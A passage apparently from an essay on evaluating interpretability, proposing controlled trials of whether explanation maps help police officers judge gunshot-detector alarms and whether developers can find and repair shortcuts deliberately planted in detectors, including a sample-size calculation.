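| Both layers | The map and the outcome evidence |
| Placebo | A map from a different clip |

If officers with both layers do no better than those with only the outcome evidence, the map isn't useful enough to show. If they do better with the real map than with the placebo, the map's content matters, not just its presence. The outcome layer has an advantage because it includes information from outside the clip. A written justification such as "person fires a handgun" doesn't, so it should be tested in a separate group.

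The clips should include all four combinations of correct or wrong decisions and sound or unsound processes. A real shooting that the detector recognised by a patrol car's lights would test whether officers reject a true alarm because its map looks odd. A false alarm triggered by the same lights would test whether they spot the shortcut, which the clinicians in Jabbour's trial mostly failed to do. About five in six clips should be false alarms, close to the proportion officers see at work. Before it sees the results, the city should decide how to weigh a missed shooting against a needless armed response.

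Such a trial has to be large. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group, with a significance level of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two rates p and q, is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The trial would need about 1,090 decisions from each group to detect a rise in correct decisions from 75 to 80 per cent, and more than that because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. Only about 175 of the 1,090 would concern real shootings, so the trial would provide little evidence about whether officers miss more of them. The trial should also track each decision to the unit that acts on it, because in Baltimore County police officers arrived with guns even though reviewers had correctly cancelled the alarm.

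Developers need a separate test because they have a different question and speed matters less to them. Guo and colleagues tried a small version, in which a judge had to tell whether a language model had learned from toxic comments, using a list of the concepts most active inside the model. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with five concepts on the list, although the first three contained nearly all the useful information. The judge was itself a language model standing in for a person, so we don't know how well human auditors would do.

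For the street camera, researchers could train several detectors, plant a shortcut in some of them, and ask developers to find and repair the faulty ones. One group would work from test results, another from traces, and a third from both. The researchers should score each repair by the detector's error rate on new clips, because a developer can identify the shortcut and still fail to remove it.
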